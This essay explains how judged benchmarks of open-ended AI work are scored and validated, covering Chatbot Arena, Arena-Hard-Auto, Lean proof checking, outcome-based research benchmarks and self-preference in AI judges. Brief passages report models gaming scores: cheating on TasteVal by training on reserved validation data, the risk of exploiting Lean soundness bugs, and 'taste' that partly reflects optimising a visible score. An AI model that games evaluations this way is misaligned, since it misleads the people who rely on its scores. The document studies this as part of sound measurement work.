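# Benchmarks Without Ground Truth: What Judged Scores of Open-Ended AI Work Measure

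## What is being scored when a benchmark has no answer key?

A benchmark, in AI research, is a set of tasks together with a rule for turning a model's outputs into a score. Developers use benchmarks to compare language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and customers use the results to choose between them. For a multiple-choice question, a program checks whether the model picked the letter that somebody marked as correct beforehand. But much of what people ask language models for, such as essays, research plans and advice, can be good in more ways than anyone could list in advance. Someone has to read the output and give an opinion, and developers now often use another language model to do this.

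*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) sorts benchmarks by whether their scores rest on ground truth or on human preference, real or approximated. Ground truth is whether an output is in fact correct or good, as settled by something other than the judge's own opinion. In a ground-truth benchmark, a program compares outputs with an answer key, runs them against tests, passes them to a proof checker or looks up a recorded outcome. HumanEval, a set of programming tasks with test cases, is one example. In a judged benchmark, the score is the opinion of people or of an AI judge, which is a language model prompted to grade or compare outputs (researchers often write "LLM-as-a-judge"). Benchmarks of either kind can cover the same subject, so a medical question can appear in both, and the same answer can get very different scores.

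### One wrong answer, four scores

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether she can take drug A, her daily heart medicine, with drug B, a painkiller. The chatbot writes four tidy paragraphs that explain how the liver clears both drugs, recommend taking them four hours apart, list symptoms to watch for and suggest talking to the pharmacist. The answer reads well, but its central advice is wrong because the two drugs are dangerous together however far apart she takes them.

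To score this against an answer key, the benchmark's maker first has to reduce the request to a question with one acceptable answer: can a patient take A and B on the same day? The key's answer is "no" and the chatbot's amounts to "yes", so the chatbot scores zero. Another model that replied only "no" would get full marks, although that answer is little help to a patient who has already taken both. The key detects the chatbot's error but leaves most of the original task unscored.

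An AI judge can also score the answer with a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached. The rubric might give three points for a direct reply, three for an explanation, two for warning signs and two for accurate safety advice. The judge can award the first eight points from the text alone, but the last two depend on whether the judge model has the fact about A and B. The answer scores ten out of ten if the model lacks that fact and still scores eight if the model has it, even though the advice could put someone in hospital. A rubric that states the fact itself ("warns against any combination of A and B") in effect contains a small answer key.

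An AI judge can also compare two answers and pick the better one. If the other answer warns against the combination in two plain sentences, the verdict depends on the judge model's knowledge, and perhaps on how much length and polish affect its choice. If the other answer makes the same mistake in clumsier prose, the fluent one wins, which is the correct result for a comparison. The record then shows a win, but not that both answers were wrong.

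The last possibility is to let the woman herself vote. She can tell which of two answers was clearer and which addressed her worry, but she asked because she didn't know the answer, so she can't tell which was true unless she looks the interaction up. Arena, the company behind the best-known voting site, acknowledges that, because checking facts by hand is slow, factuality "may not always be reflected in human preference votes".

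So the same text gets a zero, an eight or a ten, and quite possibly two wins. The zero depends on the drugs alone, but they affect the other scores only through what the judge knows about them.

### From votes to a ranking

A vote is a win for one model over another, while a leaderboard needs one number per model. Chiang and colleagues chose comparisons for their site because a consistent grading scheme is hard to set across thousands of strangers. Someone who could not say whether an answer deserves a seven or an eight can still say which of two she prefers. To get from comparisons to numbers they use a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, a relative of the Elo ratings in chess. It gives every model m a strength, written ξₘ, and sets the probability that m beats a rival n at

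P(m beats n) = 1 / (1 + e^(ξₙ − ξₘ)).

Equal strengths give one half. A program then searches for the set of strengths under which the recorded votes are most probable.

If model X wins 75 of 100 votes against model Y, its odds are 3 to 1, which puts it above Y by ln 3, or about 1.10. If Y wins 60 of 100 votes against model Z, its odds are 1.5 to 1, which puts it above Z by ln 1.5, or about 0.41. Adding the two gaps puts X about 1.50 above Z, so the formula predicts that X would win 82% of votes against Z, even though nobody has compared them. The method can therefore rank many models without votes on every pair. But it assumes that strength is a single quantity whose differences add up along a chain of comparisons, and people's preferences may not fit this assumption.

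Leaderboards usually convert these numbers to a scale like the one used in chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. A snapshot of Arena's text leaderboard lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 1506, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 1493 and IBM's small Granite 4.1 8B at 1306. Leaving aside ties and statistical adjustments, Claude would be expected to win about 76% of votes against Granite, with its 200-point lead, and 52% against Gemini, with its 13-point lead.

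The scale has no natural zero, because adding the same amount to every model's strength leaves the predictions unchanged. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* describes the score as "a relative strength rating (Elo-style), not a percentage of anything". If every model on the board gave the woman the same wrong advice, that error would not lower any model's score.

### How Chatbot Arena collects its votes

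Chatbot Arena began in April 2023 as a student project at the University of California, Berkeley, and is now a company called Arena. Chiang and colleagues counted about 240,000 votes by January 2024. Angelopoulos, the company's chief executive, puts the total above 82 million in a 2026 letter, *$100M in eight months*.

A visitor types any prompt she likes, and the platform picks two models and shows their answers side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". She may continue the conversation before she votes. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes a ballot with four buttons: one for each model, one for a tie and one for "both are bad". The platform reveals the models' names only after she votes, and according to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes on anonymous models count towards the official ranking. "Both are bad" is the only button with which a visitor could report that both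 answers are wrong, but it is of little use in a statistical model of wins and losses except as another tie.

The platform can show some pairs more often than others, and its 2024 version favored pairs of similar strength, where another vote adds the most information. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* describes the current policy. Public models mostly have equal chances of selection, the calculation reweights the votes to correct any imbalance, and a model needs at least 1,000 votes to be listed. Arena then publishes a score, a confidence interval and a range of ranks for each model. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of rivals whose whole interval lies above its own, and its worst is one plus the number whose interval reaches above the bottom of its own.

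Arena changed several parts of this process in 2026. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, since May it has also counted votes from ordinary chats that the site turned into a comparison partway through. For those votes, the calculation corrects for the advantage of the left-hand position and for whether a model comes from the same company as the one used earlier in the chat.

Arena now gives newly launched models a provisional score, AutoEval, that uses no human votes on them. Arena trains a reward model, a network that maps a prompt and an answer to one number, on millions of past votes. Arena then samples real prompts with their pairs of answers, has the new model write a replacement for one answer in each pair, and converts the difference between the two answers' reward scores into a fractional vote. These votes go into the usual calculation alongside human votes on the other models.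 A label marks the result until enough people have voted.

Readers of the leaderboard can also switch on a factuality setting, which gives a quarter of the weight to automated checks of the claims in the answers. It is off by default, so the standard ranking reflects only preference.

### How Arena-Hard-Auto replaces the voters

Waiting for thousands of visitors is no use to a developer who wants to test a new version every few days. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, built Arena-Hard-Auto to predict what the voters would prefer without asking them. Their 2024 version works like this:

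1. The team took 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena and removed duplicates, conversations of more than one turn and anything not in English.
2. Software grouped the rest into 4,000 topics by similarity of meaning.
3. GPT-4-Turbo, then one of OpenAI's leading models, checked each prompt for seven qualities, such as specificity and the need for technical accuracy, and gave a point for each. The team dropped prompts with fewer than six points and topics that averaged below five.
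4. From the surviving topics they drew 250 at random and took two prompts from each, which makes 500.
5. The model under test answers all 500 prompts. An older model, GPT-4-0314, supplies a baseline answer to each.
6. An AI judge, by default GPT-4-Turbo again, writes its own solution to the prompt, then rates on a five-point scale which of the two answers it prefers. It does this twice per prompt with the positions swapped, so each model receives 1,000 judgments.
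7. A Bradley-Terry calculation turns the judgments into a win rate against the baseline, and repeated resampling of the judgments gives a confidence interval.

No step in the scoring introduces a fact about the right answer. The nearest thing to a key is the judge model's own solution at step 6, so if that solution includes a mistaken four-hour gap between A and B, the same wrong advice in an answer will look right. Li and colleagues use the term "ground truth" for two kinds of opinion: the majority vote of three other language models on whether a prompt has the seven qualities, and the Chatbot Arena ranking itself. This isn't a defect given that their aim was to approximate human preference cheaply, but it becomes a problem when someone reads the score as a measure of correctness.

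### Why judged benchmarks spread

Chiang and colleagues note that benchmarks with answer keys became the norm partly because they are inexpensive and reproducible to run. Marking answers against a key costs almost nothing, but writing the key is expensive, especially when the questions have to be hard for strong models. Li and colleagues report that GPQA, a set of 500 multiple-choice questions from domain experts, cost over $120,000 to create. They estimate that filtering their own 200,000 prompts with GPT-4-Turbo cost about $500, and that judging one model on the finished set costs $20.

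Tests with answer keys also become less useful over time. Once the leading models all score near the top, a test no longer distinguishes between them. And because the questions stay the same, they can leak into the training data of later models, whose high scores may then reflect memory. A site where visitors type new prompts every day is much less exposed to both problems.

Still, the main reason is probably the work itself. Chiang and colleagues argue that a definitive ground truth is hard to establish for many complex tasks, and sometimes unattainable. As models took on longer jobs, people began voting on those too. *DSArena* (2026) lists Copilot Arena, where programmers choose between code completions inside their editors, and SciArena, where researchers vote on long answers drawn from the scientific literature. *DSArena* asks people to compare whole data analyses, presented as finished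 reports or slide decks, which have no answer key.

### Construct, reliability and validity

Psychologists faced this difficulty long before language models existed. They call the quality that a test is meant to measure its construct. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defines a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Anxiety is an example. For a language model's outputs, correctness and usefulness are separate constructs, and an answer can have a lot of one and little of the other.

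Reliability is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when someone repeats it. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading the score as a measure of the construct. Suppose an AI judge has learned one error in training, that a four-hour gap makes A and B safe. It grades 100 answers to the woman's question, 50 that warn against the combination and 50 that recommend the gap, and it fails all the warnings and passes all the recommendations. If it grades the same answers the next day in a different order, it returns the same verdicts. Its reliability is perfect, but every verdict is wrong as a measure of correctness. The same judge might still grade the clarity of prose well, because validity belongs to a particular reading of a score and not to the judge.

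The confidence intervals on a leaderboard measure reliability, or how far a rating might plausibly shift with a different draw of votes. The sample ranking in LMArena's *Arena-Rank* code release gives Gemini 2.5 Pro a rating of 1,124, with a 95% interval from 1,118 to 1,131. Another ten million votes would narrow that interval but would not show whether the voters can recognize a correct answer.

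The usual way to check a test's validity is to compare it with an independent criterion, such as comparing a multiple-choice spelling test with a dictation. Cronbach and Meehl considered cases where no criterion is fully acceptable. In one of their examples, a psychologist wants to know whether the way a patient counts the dots in a drawing indicates "compulsive rigidity", and uses a psychiatrist's rating as the standard. But the psychiatrist rated an easygoing patient as rigid because the patient had straightened a desk blotter, so the rating is no better a criterion than the dot counting. Researchers test AI judges against human labels, which are people's verdicts on the same items, and these labels can likewise be no better a criterion than the AI verdicts they are used to check.

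Their solution is to predict what else should be true if the test measures what its makers claim, and to check as many of those predictions as possible. Scores on a test of proneness to anxiety should correlate with sweating palms after news of a failed exam and with friends' ratings of tenseness, but not with social class or career plans, because then the test might be measuring ambition. A weak standard can even help to build a better one. People first judged temperature by touch, and they came to trust the thermometer partly because its readings roughly agreed with touch. Those readings were also steadier and fitted the regular behavior of melting solids and heated gases, and people now trust the thermometer over touch.

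The same reasoning yields testable predictions for the judge of drug advice. If its score measures correctness, the score should fall when an editor changes only the sentence about the four-hour gap from right to wrong, and it should not change when the editor only improves the prose. The score should also agree with measures that have different sources of error. A failed prediction can be hard to interpret, however. Cronbach and Meehl point out that when two tests that should agree do not, the disagreement alone cannot show whether the fault lies in one test, the other, or the definition of the construct.

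## What can serve as ground truth for an open-ended task?

A score's grounding is its link to evidence that could show the score to be wrong. Grounding helps when two scores disagree, because a grounded score rests on something other than an opinion of the output. Scores of open-ended work can be grounded, though usually for only part of the task. A program can check a proof or run code against tests, a reader can compare a claim with a document, and an experiment can succeed or fail. Where none of these is possible, experts can judge the work without hurrying. These methods are listed roughly from least to most dependent on opinion, but all of them involve someone's judgment, if only in choosing what to check.

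### Proof checkers

A mathematics paper is open-ended work because a theorem can have many proofs and no answer key lists them all, but whether a given proof holds is not a matter of taste. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model, reporting progress on 372 problems. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the company withdrew three of them the next day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction the other two relied on.

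About 45% of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. None of the three withdrawn papers included Lean code, according to Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). A reader can miss a wrong sign in an otherwise convincing proof, but a Lean proof that depends on the wrong sign won't compile.

Lean checks whether a proof establishes a statement, but people still have to confirm that the statement is the one they meant. Xena shows how easily this goes wrong with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. A hurried author might write in Lean that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3. This is false because Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still compiles the false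 statement and would only reject attempts to prove it.

Someone would notice that slip as soon as they tried to write the proof. A slip that makes the statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If the author accidentally required n to be both at least 3 and below 3, the theorem would cover no numbers, so a proof of a line or two would compile. A benchmark that gave a point for every compiled proof would count it as a success.

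The statement may also be correct but cover less than the paper claims. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, Xena counts about 38 where the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, and the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered more. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) describes a similar case from December, involving OpenAI's six papers on four-dimensional spheres. Lean accepted a proof that one space has the topology of the four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure, which is enough to disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The manuscripts also argue that infinitely many such spaces exist, which goes beyond the theorem that Lean accepted.

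A Lean expert can usually confirm the meaning of a two-line statement at a glance. But the company Axiom Math recently proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, and the theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases that fit no family. The author considers the fact that the proof compiles by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. If the definition of one sporadic group were wrong, the real group would probably be missing from the list, so the statement would be false and no proof of it should exist.

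The resources needed to check a proof in Lean vary a lot. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which runs to 13 million lines, the author's computer ran out of memory, and checking the proof took a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes. For ordinary papers, the main burden used to be translating the proofs into Lean, which models can now do. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading model can follow to check her own results. Several Lean experts are wary of rushing formalization. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, support a large coordinated effort to formalize mathematics but think a bad one would probably do lasting damage.

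Lean has had a soundness bug, a fault that can let a false proof through, and training that rewards compiled proofs could lead models to exploit such faults. It is still by far the most reliable check in this section on whether a proof holds. Lean can't determine whether a theorem was worth proving or who deserves credit for it. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (August 2026) reported a dispute of that kind, in which OpenAI took responsibility for the correctness of its results while critics objected to its academic conduct.

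### Tests and documents

For code, the nearest thing to a proof checker is a set of tests, each of which runs the program on one input and compares the result with the expected one. One task in *Research Update* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, was to write a function that returns part of a text without splitting characters such as the family emoji, which a computer stores as several symbols. The original programmer had written 26 tests for it, covering ten kinds of input. In one test, the function takes the part of "hello" from position 0 to position 3, and the expected result is "hel".

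Tests suit work with many good answers because a solution can pass even if it looks nothing like the programmer's own. The 26 tests establish how the function behaves on the inputs they contain. They don't establish how it behaves on other inputs, or anything that doesn't show in the output, such as whether a colleague could maintain the code. Once somebody has written the tests, running them again takes almost no effort.

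A document can serve as partial ground truth for the factual claims in essays and advice. If the leaflet for drug A has a warning against combining it with drug B, a reader who knows no pharmacology can mark as wrong the chatbot's advice to take them four hours apart. The check requires time to read the leaflet, and it shows only whether the answer agrees with the leaflet, which might be out of date.

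In one example from the AI Incident Database, Weikuan Gu of the University of Tennessee and his team asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. Its answers referred to retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in only three. A grader who compared such an answer with the paper behind it might judge the summary faithful without learning that the journal had retracted the paper.

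### Outcomes in the world

Some work has a result that anyone can measure. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a model-training script. Their score was the script's running time, so nobody had to rate their ideas. People working with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older Claude Opus 4.6 reached in eight.

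*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) applies this to research taste, which sounds much more like a matter of opinion. It defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results, but measures only the last two. The benchmark has eight tasks from AI research, in areas such as choosing training data and training language models. The model under test describes an experiment in words. A separate coding agent, the same one for every model, implements the experiment on a single graphics chip and reports the results, and the model then plans its next experiment. The model sees its score on one set of data during the run, but its final score comes from another set that it never sees. A run ends after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours of elapsed time.

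For comparison, 24 human experts worked under the same limits and with the same coding agent, at least two to a task. Jaffe and Sherburn take the best human attempt at each task as the baseline and compare how much chip time each side needed:

compute multiplier = expert's chip time to reach score s / model's chip time to reach score s

Here s is the lower of the two runs' final scores. If the expert used all 40 hours and the model got to the same score after 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5's multiplier, averaged over runs and tasks, is 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide mostly because there are only eight tasks and their multipliers differ enormously.

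So a model can demonstrate good research judgment without anyone having to recognize it as good. But the outcome doesn't determine which number to report. In the same benchmark runs, the compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, while the quality of their final results relative to the expert's has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Anyone who wants to know how quickly AI research is speeding up has to decide which trend is the better measure of this, and more experiments on these eight tasks can't settle that choice.

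Enforcing the rules also relies on opinion. A model can raise its score by cheating, for instance by training on data that the rules reserve for validation. To catch this, an auditor built on Opus 5.5 reviewed the records of each run, and people confirmed every submission it flagged. This step removes false alarms but doesn't find cheating that the auditor missed. The auditor flagged none of the official submissions from Opus 5.5 itself or from three other leading models.

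Another limit is that Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks with fast, low-noise scoring, which real research seldom offers. On four tasks, they removed the models' access to the scoring and told them only that a hidden score existed. The multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for Claude Opus 5.0 and from 0.14 to 0.057 for Opus 4.5. With so few tasks, neither drop is statistically significant, and the comparison puts the models at a disadvantage because the human experts had kept their access to the scoring. The result still suggests that part of what looks like taste is skill at improving a score the model can see.

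Experimental outcomes are expensive to collect. Each task took about 30 hours to design and build. An expert run cost $9,123 on average, and a run by Opus 5.5 cost $282. Opus 5.5 refused one task and did six runs on each of the other seven. Those runs cost nearly $12,000 in total, compared with $20 to put a model through Arena-Hard-Auto in 2024.

Many outcomes also take too long to arrive. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) avoids the wait by giving models a snapshot of the scientific literature from 2025 and comparing their research proposals with what the same fields published in 2026. No judge can influence that published record, but it is a weaker standard for a proposal's quality, because an excellent idea that nobody pursued in 2026 counts as a miss and a fashionable dead end counts as a hit. Single outcomes can also mislead in medicine. A patient who follows the four-hour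 advice might be lucky, so showing that the advice was bad would take records from many patients.

### Experts with ample time

Some qualities can't be checked against a later outcome. Whether a proposal for AI safety research is worth pursuing can depend on the risks of systems that nobody has built yet. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) therefore use human judgment as ground truth in *TASTE*. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals and asked experienced researchers to score them from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Keeping only the verdicts in which the researchers reported strong confidence left 92 pairs of proposals, each with a preferred proposal. They estimate that human researchers agree with these labels 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed with 60% of them, and chance would give 50%.

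Teresa Amabile's 1982 method for judging creative work relies on independent judgments from people who know the field, as *DesignTaste* (2026) notes. If five designers rate a poster separately and agree, something in the poster probably explains their agreement, but if they discuss it first, the most confident designer may have persuaded the rest. Baig and colleagues gave up some independence for the chance to catch oversights, which seems reasonable when the proposals are long and easy to misread.

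An expert verdict establishes what informed people think after examining the work carefully. Sometimes this is nearly the same as the construct the benchmark is meant to measure. In November 2026, METR had models design new AI evaluations and had its own researchers score them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers considered none of the evaluations useful. Their verdict is hard to overrule because they are the people who would use such evaluations. Expert verdicts on the distant effects of a research program are less reliable, because the experts may all share an assumption that later turns out to be false.

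Expert time is the main cost. Jaffe and Sherburn assumed a salary of $119 an hour. At that rate, having three people each spend two hours reviewing a single output costs about $700.

### Verifiable does not mean valid

A score can have firm grounding and still measure something narrower than people think. Software is the clearest example because the same code can be both tested and reviewed by experts. In open-source projects, maintainers decide whether to merge a proposed change into the official code. In its 2025 comparison, METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, 18 real tasks from two large projects. The model passed all the tests written by the original human programmer in 38% of runs. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its submissions by hand and found none that a maintainer could merge as it stood.

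Four of those 15 had passed every test. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, which these projects require, and three had missing or substandard documentation. One still had a fault in its core function, which the tests were supposed to catch. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a submission that had passed, compared with about 80 minutes for the original programmers to do the whole job. These are rough estimates from a small sample, and the projects have unusually strict standards. But problems with documentation and formatting were about as common in code that passed the tests as in code that failed, so the test score did little to predict them.

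Four maintainers of three other projects later reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The models dated from mid-2024 to late 2025. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests, even after an adjustment for inconsistency in their own decisions. That adjustment was large, because they accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that the projects had merged years earlier. The models also had only one attempt each, and might have produced acceptable code if they could have responded to a maintainer's objections and tried again, as human contributors can. Still, anyone who read the test score as the rate of finished work overestimated that rate by about a factor of two.

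Tests can also reject correct solutions. In an analysis of flaws in coding benchmarks, OpenAI points out that programmers write their tests to validate one specific change. A different solution that works just as well can fail them.

Answer keys can be wrong too. A key records its author's opinions, and its reliability depends on how carefully the author worked. Errors in the key mean that a higher score near the top of the scale can be a bad sign. If 6 of the 100 answers in a benchmark's key are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 94. A model that scores 96 must have matched at least two of the key's wrong answers, perhaps because the questions leaked into its training data or because it makes the same mistakes as the key's author.

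Few users of a benchmark have the time to look for such problems. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI launched Benchmark Reviews. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, presents it as a consistent source of information on benchmark quality. Of eight verdicts in a later issue (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), one was "Verified" and three were "Flawed". The other four benchmarks had not disclosed enough for Epoch to reach a conclusion, which is arguably as worrying as the flaws.

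A benchmark can fail to measure what it is meant to even if every answer in its key is correct. Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste*, audited their own pilot benchmark, in which models had to pick the better of two works and three human experts had supplied the labels. The preferred work came first in 95.6% of the 250 pairs, so a program that always picked the first work would get that score. A program that used only a clue in the filenames could score 91.2%. Shuffling the positions removes the first problem. But even after the shuffle, all five tested models got every pair right in the categories for books, brands and technology, because those pairs were too easy to show differences between the models.

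### When two raters can both be right

For some tasks, such as rating food, there may be no right verdict of the kind assumed so far. *TasteBench* (2026), a benchmark for predicting how people will rate food products, draws on 627 untrained tasters. They hardly agreed with one another, scoring 0.077 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Yet the ranking from averaging the whole panel's ratings was fairly stable, with a reliability of 0.825. A model can therefore be right or wrong about which of two products the panel prefers on average, even though a taster who prefers the other one isn't mistaken.

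Researchers who study how to choose AI judges use the term rating indeterminacy for items like this, where the instructions allow more than one defensible rating. It can occur even when the question isn't a matter of taste. Suppose two answers both correctly warn the woman with the heart medicine not to take the painkiller. One does so in two sentences and tells her to phone a pharmacist. The other explains the interaction and suggests safer painkillers to ask about. Raters can disagree about which is better without overlooking anything. A nurse who pictures a frightened patient might prefer the short answer, and a pharmacist who expects the woman to look for another painkiller anyway might prefer the long one.

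One remedy is to make the question more specific. If the instructions say that the patient has already swallowed both drugs, the short answer is better and the nurse and the pharmacist will probably agree. But each added detail narrows the task, and real users rarely supply such details. Another option is to accept more than one verdict as correct. The two good answers can then be ranked in either order, but any verdict that puts the four-hour advice above them is wrong. A benchmark can also define the right answer as a proportion, such as 60% of pharmacists preferring the long version, and score a judge on how well it predicts that figure. The prediction can be checked, as with the food panel, but the benchmark then measures the opinions of a particular group rather than the quality of an answer.

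A benchmark shouldn't treat the majority's choice in a 60–40 split as the truth and count the other 40% as errors. If it did, a judge that always sided with the majority would score 100% and one that always sided with the minority would score zero, though neither had made a mistake.

We can't tell from an agreement rate alone whether people disagree because they make mistakes or because they have different priorities. The 77% in TASTE could mean that every pair of proposals has a better member, which the labels identify correctly and a typical researcher misses 23% of the time. It could also mean that 54% of the pairs have a clear winner that everybody agrees on and that competent researchers split evenly on the other 46%, since 54 plus half of 46 is also 77. A model that agreed with 95% of the labels would be a better judge than the researchers in the first case, but in the second it would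 mostly have learned which way the labels happened to fall on pairs with no right answer. Giving people more time with the proposals could help distinguish the two cases, because mistakes should become rarer while real differences in priorities should remain.

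## How does an evaluation become circular?

An evaluation is circular when the standard for an output comes from the system that produced it, or from another system that makes the same mistakes. When two researchers disagree about a proposal, people at least know that one of them may be wrong. Two AI models that have learned the same error agree with each other, so there is no disagreement to alert people to it.

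An evaluation is circular to the extent that the judge shares errors with the candidate, the model whose outputs it scores. They share errors if their mistakes depend on each other, given the truth. For example, when the judge gets a question with a known answer wrong, the candidate is more likely to have made the same mistake. Agreement alone doesn't make an evaluation circular. Two competent pharmacists agree about most drug interactions because both know the facts.

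### How a worse model can win

Suppose a judge answers every question itself and accepts a candidate's answer only if the two match. Each question has one right answer, and the judge finds it 70% of the time.

A copy of the judge always gives the judge's answer, so it scores 100% even though it is right only 70% of the time. An unrelated model is right 80% of the time. Its errors are independent of the judge's, and the two never give the same wrong answer. Their answers therefore match only when both are right, which happens on 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of the questions, so the more accurate model scores 44 points lower than the copy.

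| Candidate | Actually right | Accepted by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the judge | 70% | 100% |
| Unrelated model | 80% | 56% |
| Perfect model | 100% | 70% |

In general, for a judge of this kind,

P(accept) = P(both right) + P(both wrong with the same answer).

The second term is zero for the unrelated model and 30% for the copy. The judge's false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs it accepts as right, is 0% on the unrelated model's outputs and 100% on the copy's. Someone who measured that rate on one model's outputs would learn little about how the judge treats another's.

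Partial copying can also reverse the ranking. If a third model is right 70% of the time, gives the judge's own answer on a fraction f of the questions and answers the rest independently, it scores f + 0.49(1 − f). This exceeds the unrelated model's 56% once f is above about 14%.

Real judges are less rigid than this one. The judge in Arena-Hard-Auto writes its own solution first but can still prefer an answer that differs from it. So finding the size of the effect in practice requires experiments.

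### Models that grade themselves

An evaluation becomes circular most directly when a model grades its own outputs. Researchers call the resulting bias self-preference. It is hard to measure because a strong model should prefer its own answer when that answer is better. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used questions with answer keys to separate justified preference from harmful bias. Stronger models favored themselves more, but much of that preference was justified because their answers were correct. Judges still sometimes favored their own wrong answers, particularly on questions they were bad at answering.

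A judge may be guessing when it compares answers to a question it answered badly itself. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore added a control to four earlier experiments. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was wrong or inferior and recorded how strongly it favored that answer over a better one. Then they replaced the judge's answer with another model's failed answer to the same question and repeated the comparison. On a set of math problems, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 54% of being the better answer and other models' wrong answers about 34%, so only about 20 points depended on whose answer it was.

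Across 37,448 comparisons, the control accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference, and about half of the earlier results lost their statistical significance. This is strong evidence against the idea that judges favor their own answers mainly because they recognize them. But benchmark scores may still be biased, because the 89.6% may include both guesses between answers the judge can't tell apart and wrong answers the judge mistakes for right ones. Guesses add noise to every model's score, while a judge's error raises the score of every model that makes the same error, whether or not the judge recognizes which model wrote the answer.

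Answer keys are no help with open-ended requests. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to get around this by comparing answers of equal quality, where a fair judge should have no reason to prefer its own. They had 20 models answer 100 everyday prompts, such as how to clean a showerhead. Two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10, and answers within a quarter of a point of each other counted as equal. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equal ones from other models, once in each order. Only a choice that survived the swap counted as a firm preference. To allow for general tastes, Yang and colleagues subtracted the rate at which the same model firmly chose a given answer when neither was its own:

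self-preference = rate of firmly choosing its own answer − rate of firmly choosing a given answer by another model.

LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, firmly chose its own answer in 74% of comparisons, against a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 19%, against a baseline of 42%. Of the 20 models, eight favored their own answers, nine disfavored them and three were close to neutral. Seven of the 20 failed a basic test of judging, in which one answer was much better than the other, so their figures mean little.

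The method's weak point is its definition of "equal". If GPT-5 and Gemini both undervalue something that LongCat does well, LongCat is right to prefer its own answers, but the method counts this as bias. To check the AI classification, Yang and colleagues had three experts sort 1,000 answers into groups of similar quality. The experts' groups matched the classification for 79.8% of pairs. That is respectable for cases chosen to be close, but it leaves about one pair in five in dispute. I trust the large spread between models more than the exact figure for any one of them.

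Hiding which model wrote each answer does little to reduce a judge's preference for its own work. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, measures this self-preference by comparing the rank a judge gives its own answer with the rank a panel of outside judges gives it. Self-preference fell by about 8% when the researchers revealed which model had written each answer, though they had expected it to rise. Removing the rubric didn't weaken it.

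### Judges that think like the candidate

Many leaderboards exclude the judge model from the ranking or choose a judge from another company. Excluding only the judge still leaves related models in the ranking. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which tests judges that handle images as well as text, reports a preference in nine of the 12 pairings between different models built on Alibaba's Qwen.

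Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, looked for the same effect among models with no family connection. They took 8,707 hard questions and put each to 39 models twice, once as multiple choice and once for a free-text answer. The multiple-choice version gave each model's accuracy against the key. It also showed how similar any two models were, on a measure that corrects for accuracy:

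similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often two models with those accuracies would agree if their errors were independent. Correcting for it matters because two very accurate models agree on most questions anyway. In the worked example, the copy would have a similarity of 1 to the judge, and the unrelated model would be close to 0. Two models that give different wrong answers to a question don't count as agreeing.

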